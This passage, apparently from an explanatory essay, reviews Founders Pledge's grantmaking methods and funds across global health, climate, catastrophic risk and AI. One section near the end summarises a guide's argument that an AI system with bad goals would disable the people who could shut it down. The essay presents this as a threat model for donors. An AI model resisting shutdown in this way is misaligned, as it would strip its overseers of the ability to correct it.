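| Recently founded organisations | 5 |
| Deworming research | 1 |
| Anti-corruption journalism | 1 |

Bettle argued that this record was better evidence than three early calculations, and later added that none of the grants had yet been a clear failure. By then Bettle worked at GiveWell, which the review used as its benchmark, and disclosed this. Taimaka, a malnutrition charity and one of the five young organisations, has since received GiveWell funding too.

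Whitfield answered that the reviewers did not demand GiveWell's precision and would have accepted a rough estimate that cleared the bar under cautious assumptions. He added that the calculations mattered a great deal in practice, since the fund made no grant that scored below 10x. Several of the successes came from a single charity incubator, whose supply of new charities is limited, and a different researcher would choose future grants.

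Whitfield's argument about the estimates is the stronger one. Lerner said a good analysis uses conservative inputs to show that a grant is worth making, whereas Bettle expected errors in both directions. A calculation that is as likely to be too high as too low cannot show that a grant scoring 12x is above 10x. The lack of misses is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a fund that takes risks on young charities should have some failures. It may be too early to tell.

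### The optimizer's curse

A fund that chooses the grants with the highest estimates will overestimate their value, even if its errors are honest and cancel out on average. A commenter illustrated this effect, called the optimizer's curse, with 100 possible grants that are all truly worth about 10 units. A hurried evaluator estimates their value with random errors that have a standard deviation of 3, then funds the 16 with the highest estimates. Those estimates average about 14.6, so the evaluator overstates the value of the chosen grants by about 4.6 units, or nearly half.

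Lerner replied that the problem shrinks when grants differ in true value. If their true values also have a standard deviation of 3, the estimates have a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or 4.2, and the top 16 average about 16.5. Half of the variance in the estimates reflects real differences, so the chosen grants are truly worth 13.2 on average. The overstatement falls from 4.6 to 3.2, which is still large for a fund with a bar of 10.

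The example also supports Lerner's case for speed. A perfect evaluator would pick 16 grants worth 14.6 on average, only 10% better than the 13.2 the hurried evaluator gets. If each grant is $100,000, perfect information is worth about $160,000 in total, or $1,600 for each of the 100 candidates. That would pay for a few days of research on each, not months.

Researchers working fast can therefore choose small grants well even if they estimate the grants' cost-effectiveness poorly. A donor comparing the fund with GiveWell should first shrink the fund's estimates toward the average. If the average candidate is worth 5x GiveDirectly and half the variation in estimates is error, a grant estimated at 15x has an expected value of 10x. Bettle had noticed the same pattern in practice and wrote that most things look less cost-effective the longer researchers examine them.

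An extra zero made a 12x grant look like 42x, an error ten times as large as the typical one in the example. A second person could probably have caught it in an afternoon. GiveWell makes mistakes too, and its *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (2025) lists some that led to important errors in its research on its top charities.

### What changed afterwards

Sill now leads the global health work with McGugan and Street. In 2025 Founders Pledge ran the Rapid Response Fund, a response to the US aid cuts, jointly with The Life You Can Save, a fundraising charity. According to Founders Pledge's *Improving global health and development*, over 1,300 donors gave the fund more than $13 million in six months, and it supported 13 programmes that the team expects to save 4,718 lives. That is about $2,800 a life, well below the $3,900 implied by Bettle's 2022 figures, but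 it is a forecast that depends on how many of the funding gaps other donors would have filled.

The Global Health and Development Fund then became the Catalytic Impact Fund. Founders Pledge's *Global Health & Development Program* says the new fund looks for small investments that improve whole systems, remove bottlenecks or attract much more money. The fund raised $10.5 million in 2025 and granted $1.3 million of it. The wider global health programme brought in $124.9 million that year, so most of the money went through other channels, including members' direct gifts.

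The programme's larger 2025 grants included £6 million for EIDU, which provides digital lessons in Kenya and Nigeria at $11 a student, and £3.15 million for RestoringVision, which supplies reading glasses for under $2 a person. It also gave $2.1 million to the Clinton Health Access Initiative to help ten African governments protect health services after the aid cuts. A smaller grant of $136,000 went to ARMoR, which works on access to new antibiotics.

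The new strategy makes cost-effectiveness harder to estimate, because the value of a catalytic grant depends largely on whether governments or other funders take up the programme. The reviewers objected to this kind of probability in the third grant. Four Nigerian states have put EIDU in their budgets, which is some evidence of uptake.

Giving What We Can did not re-evaluate the fund in 2025. *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* covered only GiveWell, which Giving What We Can continued to recommend, and the Happier Lives Institute, which it did not recommend. The 2024 verdict therefore still applies, although the fund has since changed its manager, name and strategy.

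## Judging climate and catastrophic-risk grants

The researchers can usually start from trial results when they assess global health grants, but nobody can run a trial of a campaign for cheaper geothermal power or of talks between American and Chinese nuclear experts. It may take decades to learn whether the money helped. Founders Pledge considers meaningful cost-effectiveness estimates practically impossible for existential risks, which are threats of human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. For such grants, the team relies on impact multipliers, forecasts and written arguments.

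### Multipliers, forecasts and red-teaming

An impact multiplier is a feature of a project that research suggests multiplies its impact. In air pollution, for example, the team favours charities that work where the air is worst, where it is still getting worse and where the sources are easiest to clean up. Researchers can check for these features with yes-or-no questions, which lets them shorten a long list quickly. If working in the worst region makes a charity 3 times as effective and using the best method makes it twice as effective, a charity that does both should be 6 times as effective as one that does neither. This calculation works only if the two advantages are separate. If the method works better because the air is so bad there, multiplying them counts part of the same advantage twice.

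The team also forecasts how each recommended charity will do, including how much money it will raise in the next year and what any evaluations will find. The researchers can then score their forecasts. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events they give a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time.

Calibration matters most to the team in policy work, where researchers may have to distinguish a 1% chance of success from a 0.001% chance. If a successful $1 million campaign would prevent a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, the expected cost is 10 cents a tonne at a 1% chance of success and $100 a tonne at 0.001%.

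The team can't determine which of these chances is right by scoring its past forecasts. If 300 campaigns each had a 1% chance of success, there would still be a 5% chance that they all failed, so the team would need hundreds of results to rule out even the higher figure. A good record on ordinary forecasts shows sound judgement, but it is weak evidence of skill with tiny probabilities.

For grants whose effects are hardest to measure, one researcher makes the case for the grant, and colleagues and outside reviewers look for flaws in it, a process called red-teaming. The team says it recommends only grants with a watertight case. At best, this means the reviewers found no serious flaw in the argument for making the grant. It doesn't mean the grant is sure to work, since the team knowingly takes long shots.

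### From cost per tonne to comparisons

The early climate work was closer to the global health method. In Founders Pledge's *New research on effective climate charities*, Halstead announced a 2018 report recommending two policy groups, the Clean Air Task Force (CATF) and the Coalition for Rainforest Nations (CfRN). The report estimated that CATF's future work would prevent a tonne of emissions for about $0.29, with a plausible range of $0.03 to $5.50. SoGive, another charity evaluator, checked both recommendations and agreed about CATF, but argued in *Why we think the Founders Pledge report overrates CfRN* that CfRN was not as good as Halstead thought. CfRN strongly disagreed with SoGive.

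The CATF estimate depended on assumed figures of 0.5%, 1% and 2% for nuclear power displacing coal. A critic on the EA Forum thought the true figures were far lower, but there was little evidence to show which were right.

The same critic had earlier challenged an estimate of $0.11 a tonne for CATF's part in winning an American tax credit for carbon capture and storage. He argued that the credit could raise emissions by keeping coal plants open when cheap wind power would otherwise have replaced them. The team had allowed a 50% chance that the credit had no effect, but no chance that it did harm. Ackva replied that the estimate illustrated how a past campaign worked and had not driven any grant, and that the credit also supported more promising uses of the technology. His reply answers the charge that a bad estimate influenced grants, but it doesn't justify leaving out the possibility of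 harm. If a policy has a 50% chance of preventing 100 million tonnes of emissions and otherwise does nothing, it prevents 50 million in expectation. If it also has a 30% chance of adding 100 million tonnes, the expected reduction falls to 20 million.

By 2021 the team had moved away from precise estimates. *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy* argued that donors could be confident about the difference in impact between two projects without knowing the impact of either. Ackva developed the idea in *How to evaluate relative impact in high-uncertainty contexts?* (2023). He drew a comparison with global health, where the broad choice of whom to help matters more than the choice of charity. Helping poor people abroad instead of at home multiplies impact by about 100, while moving from GiveDirectly to the Against Malaria Foundation multiplies it by about another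 10.

Climate is also a crowded field, so Ackva thinks studying whether a project works is less than half the job. The researcher must also ask whether someone else would have paid for it, whether other groups are already doing it, and whether existing policy would have cut the same emissions anyway.

Ackva, Phelan and colleagues (2023) gave an example of how uncertain the absolute figures are. They put the uncertainty at a factor of 3 for whether a grant would replace other funding, and a factor of 10 each for the advocacy, the resulting policy and its spread around the world. Multiplying these gave a total uncertainty of about a factor of 3,000.

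A commenter pointed out that this is wrong if the uncertainties are independent, because a high value in one step will often meet a low value in another. For bell-shaped uncertainty on a logarithmic scale, the rule is:

total factor = exp(√((ln 3)² + 3 × (ln 10)²)) ≈ 63

Ackva accepted the correction but said real grants have seven or more uncertain steps. Seven independent tenfold uncertainties combine to a total uncertainty of about 440-fold, which is still too wide to tell whether a grant clears a fixed bar such as 10x GiveDirectly.

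### Two grants compared

Ackva and colleagues then compared two imaginary organisations. Organisation A campaigns in Europe for direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. Organisation B supports geothermal power from very hot, deep rock in the United States.

| Feature | A: carbon removal | B: geothermal | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses advocacy | Yes, multiplying impact by 5 to 20 | Yes, by the same factor | Even |
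| Promotes innovation | Yes | Yes | Even |
| Technology | Direct air capture | Superhot rock geothermal | B, in over 90% of simulations |
| Region's capacity to innovate | High | High, but less certain | About even |
| Value in the worst climate futures | 20th to 40th percentile | 60th to 80th percentile | B |
| Strength of organisation | Similar | Similar | About even |
| Chance that others would not pay | Slightly lower | Slightly higher, less certain | B, slightly |

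The fifth row reflects the team's preference for solutions that would still work if the world's main climate efforts failed, because extra warming does more damage in a world that is already hot. Direct air capture is expensive and would need a lot of international cooperation, which such a world would probably lack. Geothermal power would be especially useful if wind and solar stalled.

In each of thousands of simulations, the model draws a value for each feature and multiplies the values together. B averaged 123 and A averaged 3.7, so B looked about 33 times as good as A (Ackva and colleagues give the ratio as about 40). For example, a 12-fold advantage in technology, a 2.3-fold advantage in bad futures and a 1.2-fold advantage in funding would produce a ratio of 33. B scored higher than A in 91% of simulations.

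Shared uncertainties don't affect the comparison. If advocacy multiplies impact by 5 instead of 20, both scores fall by three-quarters and their ratio stays the same. This is the best argument for the method, and the argument works well for two groups that both campaign for new technology.

The method works less well for comparing dissimilar projects. A campaign to win over American conservatives and a study of Indonesian coal plants share fewer uncertainties, so fewer cancel out when the two are compared. The scores also don't show whether either climate grant is better than a malaria grant.

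The commenter also made the good point that donors should care about the ratio of expected values, not how often B wins. Ackva agreed, and said the 91% figure was meant to show that a firm comparison was possible despite the uncertainty.

The team also uses its model to choose research topics. Suppose advocacy multiplies impact by either 0.5 or 10, with equal chances. The average is 5.25, so advocacy is the better choice today. But direct work would be better if the true figure is 0.5, so it is worth paying a researcher to find out. By 2026 the team was using a newer model to decide how much money to move to Europe after the war between the United States and Iran disrupted energy supplies. The team plans to release the tool to other organisations, according to Founders Pledge's *Grantmaking methodology for high-uncertainty contexts* (2026).

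### Where the climate money went

The Climate Fund received $55 million in 2025 and granted $38.8 million, according to Founders Pledge's *Meeting the Moment*. A $50 million anonymous gift supplied most of the income. Founders Pledge's *$178M Over Six Years* (2026) reports another $60 million in 2026, the third year in a row with a very large anonymous gift. If the $40 million gift in 2024 came from the same person, that donor has supplied about 84% of all the money the fund has received.

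DEPLOY/US, which builds up conservative groups working on climate and clean energy, received $22.8 million, nearly three-fifths of the year's grants. Ackva had warned since 2021 that climate progress was politically fragile. The team thinks policies that depend on Democratic support will keep collapsing when Republicans win, and it found that conservative climate groups as a whole received only about $30 million a year. A grant worth three-quarters of that sum makes these groups much less neglected, so the next $20 million will probably do less good.

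Other grants included:

- $5 million to Quantified Carbon, a consultancy studying how to run Asia's coal plants on low-carbon heat
- $4.3 million to the Innovation Initiative, set up by former staff of Breakthrough Energy after that funder closed its policy programme
- $2 million to the Energy Futures Initiative, which tracked staff and budget cuts at the US Department of Energy
- $1.2 million to a group coordinating advocacy for clean technology in the European Union

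The most concrete result Founders Pledge reports is that Congress kept the Energy Department's Loan Programs Office, which lends to new energy projects. DEPLOY/US had used a $1 million grant to coordinate eight conservative groups in defending the office. It is hard to say how much the grant mattered, because the energy secretary also praised the office, and it may have had enough support without the campaign.

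The fund promises to spend everything above a $10 million reserve within a year of receiving it, because delay lets countries build more power plants that will emit for decades. It has not always explained its grants as quickly as it makes them. In early 2023 a user of the EA Forum asked why it had given $1.6 million to Qvist Consulting, more than a third of its disclosed grants over the previous year. The fund had published almost nothing about the grant, and the company's website was an empty template. The user said an outsider could not judge whether the decision was reasonable, but made no accusation.

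Ackva, replying while on leave, wrote that Staffan Qvist was a leading expert on converting coal plants and had worked on some of the first studies of the idea in Poland and China. The grant paid for local teams to study it in China, India, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea over two years, or about $160,000 per country per year. Ackva thought the work would not have happened without the grant, and that a smaller trial grant would have achieved nothing. He added that the plants could use geothermal heat if nuclear power stayed expensive. The user said the answer had greatly raised his confidence. Other commenters criticised the user for not asking Founders Pledge privately first.

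The answer was good, but donors should not have had to ask for it. Founders Pledge acknowledged a backlog that year and said it had prioritized making grants over publishing its reasons. Qvist was also a director of Quantified Carbon, which received the $5 million in December 2025, so the team evidently liked the results. Xiliang Zhang of Tsinghua University, who leads a related project for the fund, told Founders Pledge that his team's research had interested leading Chinese utilities and policymakers. That is encouraging, but Zhang is a grantee, and the published record doesn't show that any plant has yet been converted as a result.

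### Great powers and catastrophic risk

Halstead also wrote the team's early report on existential risk. When Founders Pledge announced the report, it said that little of the content was new except some of the climate material, but that members were very interested in the subject. Clare then studied conflict between great powers, which could kill enormous numbers of people and would make other dangers harder to manage. According to Ackva, Ruhl used some of the climate team's ideas to compare ways of reducing nuclear risk.

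Ruhl argued that donors spend too little on what happens after deterrence fails. People in the field call this "right of boom", because it lies to the right of the first explosion on a timeline. Even if diplomats cannot prevent the first strike, working hotlines and a plan for ending the war might keep it from escalating to a thousand strikes.

The GCR Fund grew out of this research. It granted only $322,170 in 2023, its first full year, while the team advised outside donors on another $5.5 million, according to Founders Pledge. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* describes the ten grantees that received about $1.67 million from the fund in 2025.

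| Grantee | Amount | Work |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin Center and American Enterprise Institute | $400,000 | How to end a nuclear war |
| Pacific Forum | $250,000 | Nuclear talks between US, Chinese and Russian experts |
| Center for a New American Security | $250,000 | AI talks with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| INHR | $200,000 | US–China talks on AI and biosecurity |
| Institute for Progress | $150,000 | Government expertise on AI and biosecurity |
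| Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | Planning US–China talks on advanced AI |
| Tarbell Center | $100,000 | Journalism about AI |
| Arms Control Negotiation Academy | $100,000 | Teaching arms controllers about AI |
| Brookings and Hoover | $50,000 | Briefing US officials on talks with China about AI |
| Inter Mediate | $40,000 | Private diplomacy among nuclear powers |

The fund also received $8.3 million that year, much of it late in the year, and had $7.5 million left in December. The largest grant came directly from Ruhl's research. The team worked out the proposal with Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at the James Martin Center.

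Most of these grants reflect Founders Pledge's view that cooperation between great powers is a precondition for managing dangerous technology. A country that restrains its own weapons or AI may fall behind a rival that doesn't, so each needs some assurance that the other will also show restraint. Unofficial talks between retired officials and experts can maintain contact when governments have stopped speaking. Founders Pledge estimates that donors spend only $1 million to $4 million a year on such talks involving the United States, so a small fund can be a major supporter.

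"Precondition" is too strong. A government can stockpile protective equipment or require safety tests without a rival's agreement, and the fund itself pays for expertise within the US government. For the talks to prevent a catastrophe, the right people must attend, learn something and persuade their governments, policy must then change, and the new policy must matter in a crisis. If each of these five steps has a 30% chance, the chance that all five happen is 0.24%. A catastrophe may be bad enough to justify such odds, but a successful meeting is very weak evidence that the talks will prevent one.

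Founders Pledge co-founded the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers with Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens and Carnegie to fund larger nuclear projects. Its first open call drew nearly 500 applications. The partners chose 12 projects and gave them $5.44 million. The average per project was about $450,000, more than any 2025 grant from the GCR Fund.

### Ranking charities like chess players

The researchers once scored these charities in "Petrov points", named after the Soviet officer who in 1983 refused to treat a false alarm as an American attack. One point meant that a million dollars would improve the value of the entire future by a hundred-millionth of 1%. The team found the scores subjective, slow to produce and hard to explain.

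In 2023 Barnes suggested borrowing the Elo system from chess, and Founders Pledge's *How we use Elo ratings to evaluate long-term funding opportunities* describes the result. The researchers compare two charities on their impact multipliers and pick a winner, which takes rating points from the loser. An upset moves more points. The standard chess formulas are:

expected score for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

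A's new rating = old rating + 32 × (result − expected score)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. For example, an invented group that briefs the US government on all kinds of biological threats starts with the standard rating of 1000 and is compared with a vaccine laboratory rated about 1156. Both address extreme threats, but the group covers more of them and influences government spending, so it wins. Its expected score was 0.29, so it gains 32 × (1 − 0.29), or about 23 points. The team then converts ratings so that every 200 points means a tenfold difference in impact. On that scale, the win raises the group's final score from 100 to 130.

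The system is quick, and researchers have to defend each verdict. But a win shows only which charity is better, and the formula turns it into a claim about *how much* better. Suppose two charities both start at 1000 and one is always judged slightly better. Its score is 1.4 times the other's after one comparison and more than 10 times after nine, although nobody has learned anything new. Repeated wins are fresh evidence in chess because either player might win the next game, but a researcher who repeats a comparison will usually reach the same verdict.

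The team is considering replacing wins with probabilities, which would help if researchers also recorded the size of each difference. The team keeps its real ratings confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much this problem affects the ratings.

### The case for waiting

Unlike the Climate Fund, the Patient Philanthropy Fund bets that its money will do more good if it is invested now and granted later. If investments grow 5% a year after inflation, $1 million becomes $11.5 million in 50 years. With a 1% chance each year of losing everything, the expected sum is about $6.9 million. Waiting then does more good as long as grants in 50 years are at least a seventh as effective per dollar as grants today.

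That could easily be true in ordinary times. It looks much less likely if AI or a war could decide humanity's future within a few years, which is the concern behind the GCR programme. Founders Pledge describes the two funds as complementary and lets donors divide their money according to their own view of the timing. Giving to both is a reasonable hedge, but a stronger case for one fund means a weaker case for the other.

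### Advanced AI

The team's guide to AI for philanthropists argues that developers must give a powerful system the right goal and make sure the system adopts it, both on the first try. People would shut down a system they caught misbehaving, so a system with bad goals would have a reason to disable them first. The guide also argues that competition pushes developers to take risks that fall largely on everyone else.

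One commenter disputed the "first try", arguing that the first general AI systems would be too weak to overpower humanity, so people would have many chances to learn from failures before a dangerous system arrived. He cited the modest abilities of the systems of the time and their gradual progress on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Both observations are out of date. AI systems are now far more capable, and the best ones score so close to the maximum on MMLU that the test can no longer measure their progress. Founders Pledge says advanced systems are arriving sooner than expected. The commenter's main point still holds, since developers still learn something from each generation about the next, but faster progress gives them less time to apply what they learn.

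He also doubted that developers had an incentive to race, because an AI catastrophe would kill them too. He thought the real problem was ignorance of the consequences, which called for research more than for taxes or similar rules. The guide's argument is stronger here. A company keeps most of the profit from moving first but bears only a tiny share of the harm from a worldwide disaster. If its managers expect a rival to build the same system anyway, holding back may not make them much safer.

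Seven of the GCR Fund's ten grants in 2025, worth about $990,000, dealt mainly with AI. The grant for talks with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan reflects their importance in making advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. For 2026, Founders Pledge lists three priorities: ways to test and control AI systems outside the laboratory, exercises that prepare policymakers for more advanced AI, and advocacy that can survive a change of government.

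Nobody outside Founders Pledge appears to have published an evaluation of the GCR Fund. Giving What We Can stopped recommending the fund when it changed its policy on evaluators. It once planned to evaluate the fund but has not published the results, though donors can still give through its platform. Other funders have joined some of the team's projects, including a programme on great powers and extreme risks at the US National Academy of Sciences. Their support suggests that they found the projects promising, but donors can't judge from it how well the fund chooses its grants.
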